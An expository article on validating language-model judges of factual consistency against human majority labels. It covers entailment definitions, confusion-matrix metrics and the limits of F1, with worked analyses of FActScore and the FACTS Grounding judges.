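# Language Models as Judges of Factual Consistency: Validation Against Human Majority Labels and the Limits of F1

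## Grading a response for entailment, and scoring the grader

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write from a source text, such as an article to summarise or a contract the user has asked about. Some of what they write has no basis in that source. A response is *grounded*, or *factually consistent*, when the source supports every claim in it that needs support. People can check this by comparing the two texts, but that takes time, so developers who need thousands of verdicts usually use another language model, the *judge*. To test the judge, they ask people to label a few hundred of the same responses, compare those labels with the judge's verdicts, and report the result as one number, often a score called F1. That number depends on the definitions of "support" behind the labels and the verdicts, and on the formula used to compare them.

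### A source and three claims

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models write from long documents, includes this example source in its instructions for a judge: "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." The source supports the claim "Apples are red" and contradicts "Bananas are green". It neither supports nor contradicts "Bananas are cheaper than apples", because it contains nothing about price. Only the claim about red apples is grounded. Researchers commonly combine the other two cases into one class, ungrounded; *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) does so for every dataset that came with three labels. A sentence such as "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support, so it cannot be marked ungrounded.

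*Entailment* is the relation between a source and a claim it supports. Linguists define it strictly: A entails B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. Language technology researchers use the word more loosely, for what a reader of A would conclude. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes early guidelines that told annotators to accept an inference if it was "very probable (but not completely certain)". In one of Poliak's examples, a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the official label is that this entails that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. Strictly it does not, since some people may have been interviewed twice, but hardly any reader would care about that possibility.

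Being supported by a source is also different from being true. Another example in the same survey pairs the statement that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany with the claim that Becker is a Wimbledon champion. The claim is true, but its label is "not entailed" because the statement does not establish it. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) includes this distinction in its definition, which requires a text to be faithful to its source whether or not it is correct. The paper's reason is that judging whether something is true in general depends on what the person checking it knows and believes, while everyone can read the source. Under this definition, a response that faithfully repeats a false statement from its source is grounded. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a recent overview of the field, calls the two properties "source faithfulness" and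 "factuality". A judge with wide general knowledge can easily confuse them and pass a true addition that the source does not contain, so one of the FACTS Grounding prompts tells the judge to ignore world knowledge unless it is trivial.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge consists of a language model and a prompt, the written instruction that goes with each example. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) used a simple prompt that supplied an article and a summary and asked for a yes or no on whether the summary was consistent with the article. It defined consistency as the article supporting all the information in the summary. A second version asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The reply must still be converted into a label, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent",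 both of which Luo and colleagues counted as inconsistent.

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates, which differ mainly in how finely they divide the response. In the simplest, the judge is given the user's question, the source and the whole response, and labels the response "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". In another, the judge writes out each sentence with its own label before giving a final answer. A span-by-span template uses a separate query for each span of the response. In the most elaborate, the judge gives each sentence a label, a short reason and, where one exists, a relevant excerpt from the source. A follow-up query can then give the judge only the sentence and the excerpt, to check again whether the excerpt entails the sentence.

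All of these have to end in one verdict on the response. FACTS Grounding counts a response as grounded only if every claim in it is grounded or needs no grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which contains the second version of the benchmark, uses newer judges but keeps the same rule.

The rule makes sense when one invented sentence in a long answer could harm the reader. But it is harder on long responses than on short ones, because small error rates in the judge add up. Suppose a response makes 20 claims, all of them supported, and a claim-by-claim judge wrongly rejects one supported claim in a hundred, independently each time. The response then passes with probability 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so the judge wrongly fails nearly one in five fully supported responses of that length. Belikova and Rykov point out that scores for claims and scores for whole responses are not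 directly comparable, and this is one reason.

### From entailment classifiers to prompted models

Researchers were grading entailment long before chatbots existed. A test suite called FraCaS offered about 350 hand-made problems in the mid-1990s, and a series of public challenges followed in the 2000s. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,000 sentence pairs, enough to train neural networks as entailment classifiers, which take two texts and return the probability that one entails the other. The classifiers at first did badly on summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite an early attempt with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. They attributed the problem to length, because the classifiers had been trained on single sentences and were now given whole articles. Their remedy was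 to compare each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the article, and one version then averages the best matches. In their illustration, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67, though the one-claim rule would fail that summary. Honovich and colleagues, in *TRUE*, then brought 11 existing datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrase into one benchmark with two labels, and ran 12 automatic methods on it. They scored each method by ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random grounded example above a random ungrounded one, on which guessing earns 50 out of 100. Two entailment classifiers averaged 81.5 and 81.4, and a method that generates questions from the response and looks for the same answers in the source averaged 80.7. The next best method had 72.2. Averaging the top three methods' scores for each example gave 86.0.

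Soon after, Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the yes-or-no prompt, with no training for the task, on the six datasets that Laban and colleagues had gathered. With step-by-step reasoning, it had the best result on three of them, but on FactCC it trailed the sentence-pair method by ten points of balanced accuracy (79.5 against 89.5). On five of the six datasets, it recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries but was much worse at catching inconsistent ones. On Polytope, where its balanced accuracy was 61.4, the figures imply that it caught fewer than 28% of the inconsistent summaries. One summary it passed had dropped the words "half of" from a statement about where a company's income came from, and so attributed all of the income to welfare recipients. When shown that summary next to a correct one, ChatGPT picked the correct one and explained why. Luo and colleagues suspected that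 it was relying on shared wording, which fits the pattern but is hard to prove from outputs alone. The 2023 model is long out of date, but its results still show that a single score averaged over both kinds of summary hides which kind the judge gets wrong.

### How people's votes become a label

The human label is usually decided by vote. Bowman and colleagues established this procedure on about 57,000 of their pairs. The worker who wrote each pair had already labelled it as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true. Four more workers then labelled the pair, and a label became official if at least three of the five people had chosen it. About 98% of the pairs got an official label, although all five people agreed on only 58%. Bowman and colleagues left the other 2% out of training and testing. *A Broad-Coverage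 Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), a successor with more varied texts, follows the same procedure.

Validations of judges tend to use fewer annotators. Three annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so no example is dropped for lack of one. *SciIntBench* (2026), on whether models respect the norms of research integrity, uses the majority label from three annotators. *AMA-Bench* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, uses at least two and adds a third if needed to settle disagreements.

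Older datasets often need their labels converted first, and some conversions are stricter than others. For some of the summaries in TRUE, three people had voted on each sentence separately, and Honovich and colleagues called a summary consistent only if a majority judged each sentence consistent. For the dataset SummEval, they required a top score from all three experts, which is unanimity rather than a majority. A judge's measured agreement with human labels can therefore depend on which rule produced them.

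A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) had at least ten people label each pair and explain their choices. In one pair, the source mentions that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the claim is that thousands of people come to see them. The earlier annotators had all chosen neutral, but the new ones gave 73% of the weight to neutral, 23% to entailment and 4% to contradiction. One person chose entailment because museums generally draw crowds, which makes thousands of visitors likely. Another chose neutral because the source gives no visitor numbers. The first reading is reasonable if entailment only requires the claim to be "very probable", yet a judge that passes the claim is marked wrong, and the error counts as much as passing the claim about green bananas. Some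 labels are also wrong, as Honovich and colleagues found when they reread hard examples.

### The two-by-two table

Once every response in the validation sample has a majority label and a verdict from the judge, four counts describe the whole comparison.

| | Majority label: grounded | Majority label: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: grounded** | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| **Judge: ungrounded** | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

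"Positive" here means grounded. Some authors instead treat errors as the positive class, as Luo and colleagues do when they discuss their results. This swaps the names of several scores.

*Sensitivity* is the share of grounded responses that the judge labels grounded, and *specificity* is the share of ungrounded responses that it labels ungrounded. Each is calculated from one column of the table. *Precision* is calculated from one row, and is the share of the responses the judge put in a class that belong there. *Recall* is the share of the responses in a class that the judge labels correctly, so sensitivity is recall for the grounded class and specificity is recall for the ungrounded class. F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be.

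*Cohen's kappa* adjusts accuracy, the share of responses on which judge and majority agree, for the agreement expected by chance. With N responses in total, chance agreement is [(TP + FP)(TP + FN) + (FN + TN)(FP + TN)] / N², the share of responses on which the two would be expected to agree if the judge assigned the same number of "grounded" verdicts at random. The adjustment matters most where one label dominates, because two labellers who nearly always choose "grounded" will agree on most responses even if they read none of them.

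A hypothetical judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 grades two samples of 1,000 responses each. In the first, 500 responses are grounded, and the counts are TP = 450, FN = 50, FP = 100 and TN = 400. In the second, 900 are grounded, and the counts are TP = 810, FN = 90, FP = 20 and TN = 80.

| Score | Formula | 50% grounded | 90% grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
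| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision, grounded | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Precision, ungrounded | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| F1, grounded | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| F1, ungrounded | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | (F1 grounded + F1 ungrounded) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.70 | 0.53 |
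| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The judge has not changed, but its F1 for grounded responses rises from 0.86 to 0.94 and its F1 for ungrounded responses falls from 0.84 to 0.59. The latter falls because precision drops. Grounded responses are so common in the second sample that the 90 the judge wrongly rejects outnumber the 80 ungrounded ones it rightly rejects, so more than half of its "ungrounded" verdicts are wrong. Macro-F1 also falls, as does kappa, because chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.76. Accuracy rises. Reporting several of these metrics together, as *DocScope* (2026) does with accuracy, kappa and macro-F1 in its validation of factual-consistency judges, does not solve the problem, since all three depend on the mix of grounded and ungrounded responses. That mix varies more across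 real samples than in this example, with the grounded share in the TRUE datasets ranging from 10.2% to 81.6%.

F1 for the grounded class also has the defect that its formula omits TN. Correct verdicts on ungrounded responses therefore add nothing to the score directly, even though most people want a grounding judge in order to detect those responses. On the 90% sample, a judge that labelled every response grounded without reading it would have an F1 of 0.95, slightly above the real judge's 0.94, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 and its kappa and Youden's J would both be zero.

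Different scores can favor different judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B finds 47 and raises 69 false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy, macro-F1 and F1 for violations, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and they have a good argument for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. Someone who must investigate every alarm by hand might still prefer B, and would want to know its precision on the mix of responses they actually receive.

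Balanced accuracy stays steady when the mix of labels changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new sample with subtler errors can lower specificity, which lowers balanced accuracy regardless of the mix.

### From verdicts to a reported share

Developers rarely want the judge's score for its own sake. They want the *true share*, the fraction of a model's responses that are grounded, and what they get is the *judged share*, the fraction that the judge calls grounded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both start from the equation that connects them:

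judged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first product is the share of responses that are grounded and that the judge passes, and the second is the share that are ungrounded but that it passes anyway. With the judge above, a model with a true share of 50% gets a judged share of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 55%, and a model with a true share of 90% gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 83%. The judged share is therefore too high for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28, which is 40 multiplied by Youden's J. The two errors cancel only at a true share of two thirds, where the judge wrongly rejects as many responses as it wrongly passes.

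If sensitivity and specificity are known, one can correct the judged share by solving the equation for the true share. An F1 score does not contain enough information for that. Suppose a second judge has sensitivity 0.75 and specificity 1.0. On the half-grounded sample, its F1 for grounded responses is the same as the first judge's, 6/7 or about 0.857, but it would label 37.5% of the responses as grounded, while the first judge labels 55%.

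## FActScore: judging single facts and estimating a total

A judge with a lower F1 can give a more accurate total. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, which measures how much of a model-written biography Wikipedia supports. They scored each candidate judge against human labels twice, once on its verdicts on single facts and once on the overall percentage it produced, and the best judge often differed between the two scores. The models are now obsolete, but the arithmetic behind this difference applies to any judge.

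### From a biography to a percentage

FActScore grades *atomic facts*, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances breaks into eight atomic facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Min and colleagues chose this small unit because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. FACTS Grounding's rule gives a whole response one verdict, so a biography with one unsupported fact out of thirty would fail, just like a biography with thirty unsupported facts. FActScore would give the first biography 97%.

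In the automatic version, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, splits the biography into facts. For each fact, a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The judge receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". The score for one biography is the fraction of its facts judged to be supported. A model's FActScore is therefore a judged share of facts instead of responses, averaged over the biographies it wrote and leaving out the prompts it declined to answer.

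A high score does not guarantee a good biography. FActScore gives every fact the same weight, and *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that the score dropped by only about 5–7% when responses got the key information wrong. A model can also raise its score by writing less, as *TriQua* (2026) points out. Min and colleagues gave the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen.

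### The human labels

For the validation, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, across four world regions and five levels of prominence. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, for a biography of each person. The answers averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. InstructGPT drafted the lists of facts and freelancers corrected them. A different group, with experience in fact-checking, then labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. In the Garcia example, Wikipedia did not support the claim that she had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so the fact that it is a TV show was irrelevant. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score just as unsupported ones do. The human labels gave totals of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

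Labelling cost about $4 per biography, so for 90% of the data only one person labelled each fact, and those labels are not majority votes. For the other 10%, two people labelled each fact independently and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the facts for the three systems. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to facts that were open to debate, and 21% to plain mistakes. One debatable fact was "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". The title of Fischer's Wikipedia page includes the word "inventor", but Wikipedia also credits Alexander Graham Bell with inventing the metal detector about forty years before Fischer patented one.

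Min and colleagues also checked 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found support for three elsewhere on the web.

### Two scores for the same judge

The first validation score is F1 for the unsupported class, calculated over all the facts together. The second, which Min and colleagues call the error rate, is the distance in percentage points between the FActScore that a judge produces and the human one. The name is a little misleading, since a judge can be wrong about many facts and still have an error rate of zero.

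The two main judges were ChatGPT and a small open model, Inst-LLaMA, and both received the retrieved passages. Inst-LLaMA also had a second check, which hides each word of the fact in turn and uses a separate model to estimate how probable the hidden word is. A fact then counts as supported only if Inst-LLaMA and this check both accept it. The table gives F1 out of 100, followed by the error in the total, with a plus sign for an overestimate.

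| Judge | InstructGPT (human total 42.5) | ChatGPT (58.3) | PerplexityAI (71.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with retrieval | 87.5 / +5.1 | 80.2 / +6.8 | 65.8 / +0.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA, with retrieval and second check | 83.2 / −1.4 | 70.5 / +0.4 | 53.3 / −9.9 |
| Inst-LLaMA, with retrieval | 78.7 / +14.1 | 61.9 / +17.1 | 51.1 / +0.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, without retrieval | 61.2 / +7.1 | 52.2 / −7.8 | 31.4 / −34.7 |
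| Random verdicts | 52.2 / +7.5 | 45.0 / −8.3 | 25.7 / −21.5 |
| "Unsupported" every time | 71.4 / −42.5 | 58.3 / −58.3 | 30.9 / −71.5 |

ChatGPT has the highest F1 in every column. But Inst-LLaMA with the second check comes closer than ChatGPT to the human total for two of the three systems, and is far off only for PerplexityAI. Inst-LLaMA without the second check produces the most accurate total in the table, 0.1 points from the human one, even though its F1 on those biographies was only 51.1.

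Min and colleagues report an error rate under 2% for their estimator. No single judge in the table achieves that for all three systems. Reaching it requires choosing the best judge for each system, which takes the human labels that the estimator was meant to replace. For a new model, Min and colleagues advise running both main judges and reporting how well the results correlate.

### Why errors cancel

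In the notation of the two-by-two table, FP is now the number of unsupported facts that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of supported facts that it rejects. Errors of either kind lower F1, but the error in the total depends on the difference between them:

estimated share − human share = (FP − FN) / N

FActScore averages over biographies instead of pooling all the facts, so the equation is only approximate here.

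Min and colleagues did not publish the four counts, but we can roughly reconstruct them from the published scores. A judge that calls every fact unsupported has an F1 of 2u / (1 + u), where u is the unsupported share. For ChatGPT's biographies that F1 is 58.3, so u is about 41%, which fits the human total. Combining this share with each judge's F1 and its error in the total shows that, per 100 facts, ChatGPT as a judge wrongly accepted about 11 and wrongly rejected about 4. Inst-LLaMA with the second check made about 12 errors of each kind. It therefore made about 24 errors to ChatGPT's 15, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out in the total. The counts for ChatGPT agree with Min and colleagues' finding that most of its errors were unsupported facts it had accepted.

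The second check helped mainly by making Inst-LLaMA stricter. Without it, the model accepted the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name. Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect, and the check rejected the claim. Across all the facts, the check lowered the estimate for each system by 10 to 17 points. This removed overestimates of about the same size for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but PerplexityAI's score had not been overestimated, so its estimate ended up almost ten points too low.

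For a judge with fixed error rates, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out at only one true share of supported facts. PerplexityAI's biographies contained more supported facts that a strict judge could wrongly reject, and fewer unsupported ones that it could wrongly accept. An accurate total on one model's output is therefore weak evidence that the judge's total will be accurate on another's, especially if the second model is much better or worse than the first.

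### Baselines that read nothing

The bottom rows of the table provide baselines for the others. On InstructGPT's biographies, labelling every fact unsupported gives an F1 of 71.4, higher than the 61.2 of Inst-LLaMA without retrieval. The baseline also scores higher on ChatGPT's biographies, by 58.3 to 52.2. Macro-F1 would have halved the baseline of 71.4 to 35.7, because a judge that never labels a fact supported has an F1 of zero for the supported class.

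Random verdicts can also achieve a low error rate. They produce an estimate of about 50% for any set of biographies, so the error is small when the true share of supported facts is near 50%. Their estimates were off by 7.5 points for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT, compared with 14.1 and 17.1 for Inst-LLaMA with retrieval. But random verdicts are no use for finding the unsupported facts in a biography or for comparing two models, since every model would get about the same score.

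Katranidis and Barany (2024) warned in *FaaF* against a related mistake, comparing F1 scores across samples with different mixes of true and false facts. They took 281 facts from full answers to 50 questions and had judges decide whether each of three answers supported them: the full answer itself, an answer that a model had written without seeing the source, and a deliberately poor answer. By human labels, these answers supported 100%, 30.6% and 8.5% of the facts. On the full answers, every judge's F1 for unsupported facts was zero because there were none to find, even though the judges' estimated totals were nearly right. Katranidis and Barany therefore compare F1 only between methods tested on the same kind of answer. The same caution applies to the FActScore results. ChatGPT's F1 falls from 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies to 65.8 on PerplexityAI's, but this drop alone doesn't show that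 ChatGPT judged the second set less well, because the F1 for calling everything unsupported also falls, from 71.4 to 30.9.

Their experiment also shows that one-sided errors can make the estimated total much too high. They used a "True or False" prompt modelled on FActScore's with four judges from the GPT and Claude families. The estimated totals were less than 2 points off on the full answers, but 24 to 43 points too high on the answers written without the source and 44 to 78 points too high on the poor answers. The GPT models accepted many facts that the text did not support. With the Claude models, the main cause was the program that read their replies. Claude often began by restating the task of deciding whether the claim was "true or false", and a program that searched for those words could mistake this for a verdict. In both cases nearly all the errors were towards "true", so there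 were few opposite errors to offset them.

FaaF, short for "Facts as a Function", replaces the free-text reply with a form that has one field for each fact and accepts only certain answers. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's error on the poor answers from 44.1 points to 8.5, and to 6.7 when the form also allowed "not clear". Validation on the full answers alone would not have shown the need for this change, because a program that always answered "True" would have had an error of zero on them.

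A score that does not depend on the mix of labels, such as balanced accuracy, does not show how far a judge's estimate of a total will be off. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five judges on 11 datasets of claims and source documents. On one dataset of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small classifier, overestimated it by 11.2, even though the two had the same balanced accuracy. When Godbole and Jia counted a whole summary as unsupported if any claim in it was, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

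They also adjusted one judge's threshold, the score above which it accepts a claim, using labelled outputs from one model, and then estimated totals for five others. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy increased the average error in the totals on all four datasets. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the error rose from 3.9 points to 14.8. Choosing the threshold that gave the most accurate total reduced it to 1.9, so a judge used to estimate totals has to be validated on its totals.

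### A correlation of 0.99

FActScore is better at ranking models by accuracy. Both main judges put the three systems in the same order as the human labels. Min and colleagues then ran the judges on 6,500 new biographies, which covered 500 other people and came from 12 models and a set of human-written texts. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that they respond to the same differences between models, but it only compares the judges with each other. No one had labelled the new biographies, which would have cost about $26,000. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap between two sets of scores, or by one set being more spread out than the other.

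*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) shows how large such a gap can be. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the method with open models, first testing four new judges on the facts that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. Qwen's estimate was only 0.3 points off the human total for InstructGPT but 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Olmo's estimates were 11 to 25 points too high for all three systems. Gemma had the smallest errors overall, at 6.3 points too high for InstructGPT, 1.7 too high for ChatGPT and 4.2 too low for PerplexityAI. All four judges made the systems look more alike than they were. The human totals for InstructGPT and PerplexityAI are 29 points apart, but the judges' estimates were between 10 and 19 points apart, as one would expect from judges that make errors in both directions.

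In the final version, Olmo splits the text and Gemma checks the facts. Lage and Ostermann ran it on the original biographies from ten of the models, and its scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with those of each original judge. But it gave ChatGPT 46.5%, while the original judges gave the same biographies 71.6% and 60.4%. Without human labels for those texts, it is hard to say which score is closest to the truth. The rankings also differed slightly. One of the original judges placed ChatGPT half a point above GPT-4, while the other two methods placed GPT-4 first.

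### The method in 2026

Researchers still use FActScore with newer judges. *It's All Training* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3 to split what models write about 500 Wikipedia subjects into single facts and check each one. It computes confidence intervals by resampling subjects instead of facts, because facts about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together. Treating thousands of such facts as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

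Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used FActScore's biography prompts with a successor method, VeriScore, which checks claims against evidence from the web. When they checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia page instead, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed. The choice of source text affected the scores more than any of the five training methods they compared.

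Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably underestimates how much of the text is supported. ChatGPT's errors in 2023 were also one-sided, but in the opposite direction. The model that Amatya and colleagues started from scored 35% on the biographies, and if VeriScore's error rates were the same there, the true share of supported claims would be about 57%.

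## FACTS Grounding: choosing judges by macro-F1

Macro-F1 gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight, so a judge cannot score well by passing every response. FACTS Grounding used it to choose three judges for its public leaderboard. Their macro-F1 scores were almost the same, between 69.7 and 71.5, but one judge passed 56% of the ungrounded responses and another passed 32%. The paper reports error rates for every judge and prompt tested, in enough detail to recover the counts behind the scores.

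### The benchmark

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, each consisting of a document, a user's request about it and an instruction to answer only from the document. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), gives the maximum document length as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words; the average is 2,500 tokens. About half of the documents are medical or legal. Hired raters wrote the requests, avoiding any that called for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. One rater asked how the robots that clean skyscraper windows work, and what they mean for the people who do that job now. Of the prompts, 860 are public and 859 are kept private to make it harder to tune a model to the test.

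A response fails if it contains a single ungrounded claim. Three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each give a verdict on every response. The leaderboard score is the average of the shares of responses that each judge passes, not the result of a vote, so any judge that is too lenient or too strict shifts the score.

A model could do well on such a test by writing very little. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could give the grounded but useless answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The same three models therefore also check whether each response addresses the request, and a response that all three consider inadequate counts as inaccurate.

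This filter catches few inadequate responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled responses, and the rates they report fit 150 inadequate and 300 adequate responses. (They don't define the positive class for this test, but it must be "inadequate", because the filter removed so few responses from the leaderboard.) With the chosen prompts, Claude caught 56 of the 150, Gemini 39 and GPT-4o 29. Since all three have to agree, the filter can have caught at most 29, or 19%. Jacovi and colleagues wanted it to remove only the worst responses, and it lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%.

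### Seven prompts for each judge

Jacovi and colleagues ran seven grounding prompt templates on each of the three judges and compared the verdicts with human labels on a private set of responses. They call the human labels "golden labels" and do not say how many people labelled each response. For each judge, they kept the template with the highest macro-F1.

No template was best for all three judges. Gemini and GPT-4o did best with the JSON template, which requires reasons and excerpts in a structured format. With that template, Claude rejected more than a third of the grounded responses. It did best with the "implicit span-level" template, which requires only sentence labels and a final answer.

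The JSON template instructs the judge to be "very strict" and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable. With this template, all three judges rejected more responses, both ungrounded and grounded, than with an alternative version that lacks the instruction. Adding the follow-up query made all three reject still more of both. GPT-4o's rejection rate for grounded responses rose from 17% to 39%.

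### Recovering the counts

Jacovi and colleagues state that the sample had 402 responses, 87% of them grounded, but their error rates do not fit those numbers. The share of ungrounded responses that a judge passes must be a whole number divided by the number of ungrounded responses. All 21 printed shares are whole numbers out of 62. For example, 20.97% is 13 out of 62 and 56.45% is 35 out of 62. The 21 shares of grounded responses that the judges rejected are all whole numbers out of 344. That makes 406 responses, 84.7% of them grounded, and accuracies calculated from these counts match the printed ones to the second decimal.

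We calculated the counts, judged shares and intervals below from the printed rates. The last row is a baseline that labels every response as grounded.

| Judge and template | Macro-F1 | F1, grounded | Accuracy | Ungrounded passed (of 62) | Grounded rejected (of 344) | Judged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, JSON | 71.5 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 35 (56%) | 18 (5%) | 88.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implicit span-level | 70.2 | 90.1 | 83.5 | 28 (45%) | 39 (11%) | 82.0% |
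| GPT-4o, JSON | 69.7 | 87.8 | 80.5 | 20 (32%) | 59 (17%) | 75.1% |
| Always "grounded" | 45.9 | 91.7 | 84.7 | 62 (100%) | 0 | 100% |

The three judges are within two points of each other on macro-F1, yet they would rate 89%, 82% and 75% of the same 406 responses as grounded, compared with 85% by the human labels. Gemini is too lenient and GPT-4o too strict. Macro-F1 hides this difference because it averages the F1 scores for the two classes, so a lower score in one partly offsets a higher score in the other. Gemini's F1 is higher than GPT-4o's for grounded responses (92.5 vs. 87.8) but slightly lower for ungrounded ones (50.5 vs. 51.5).

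Averaging the judges helps because Gemini's overestimate offsets part of GPT-4o's underestimate. Their mean judged share is 82.0%, 2.7 points below the labels. The offset depends on including both strict and lenient judges, since averaging two strict judges would have given a worse estimate than Gemini alone.

The choice of score mattered, because the baseline beats both Claude and GPT-4o on accuracy and on F1 for the grounded class. If Jacovi and colleagues had chosen templates by either of those scores, they would have given Claude one named after SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and GPT-4o the simplest template. Claude passed 55 of the 62 ungrounded responses with the first, and GPT-4o passed 58 with the second. Choosing by macro-F1 avoided both templates. It was a much better criterion than accuracy, though it still allowed a judge that misses more than half of the errors.

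### How much 62 responses can show

Only 62 of the 406 responses are ungrounded, so the sample gives a rough estimate of how often a judge passes ungrounded text. Gemini passed 35 of them. If we treat the 62 as a random sample of ungrounded responses, the 95% interval for the share Gemini passes is about 44% to 68%. The interval for GPT-4o is 22% to 45%, which barely overlaps with Gemini's. The interval for the share of grounded responses that Gemini wrongly rejects is narrower, at 3% to 8%, because the sample has 344 grounded responses.

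The uncertainty carries over to macro-F1, since half of it is the F1 for ungrounded responses. By a standard approximation, Gemini's 71.5 has a margin of error of about six points in either direction. Claude's best template beat the next one by 1.4 points. Both templates were tested on the same responses, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate samples, so a six-point margin doesn't rule out a real difference of 1.4 points. Calculating the uncertainty in that lead would require the individual verdicts, which are not public.

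Choosing the best of seven templates and then quoting its score from the same sample also biases that score upward. Part of the winning template's lead is usually luck, such as examples that happened to suit it, so its score would tend to be lower on a fresh sample. Jacovi and colleagues followed good practice in using responses from outside the leaderboard, but they used the same responses to choose the templates and to report the scores.

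### Other templates that could have won

Balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend for comparing models, would have picked different templates for two of the judges.

| Judge | Template | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Judged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | implicit span-level (best macro-F1) | 70.2 | 71.8 | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | span-level (best balanced accuracy) | 68.9 | 78.3 | 69.0% |
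| Gemini 1.5 Pro | JSON (best macro-F1) | 71.5 | 69.2 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | JSON with follow-up query (best balanced accuracy) | 64.9 | 70.8 | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | JSON (best on both) | 69.7 | 75.3 | 75.1% |

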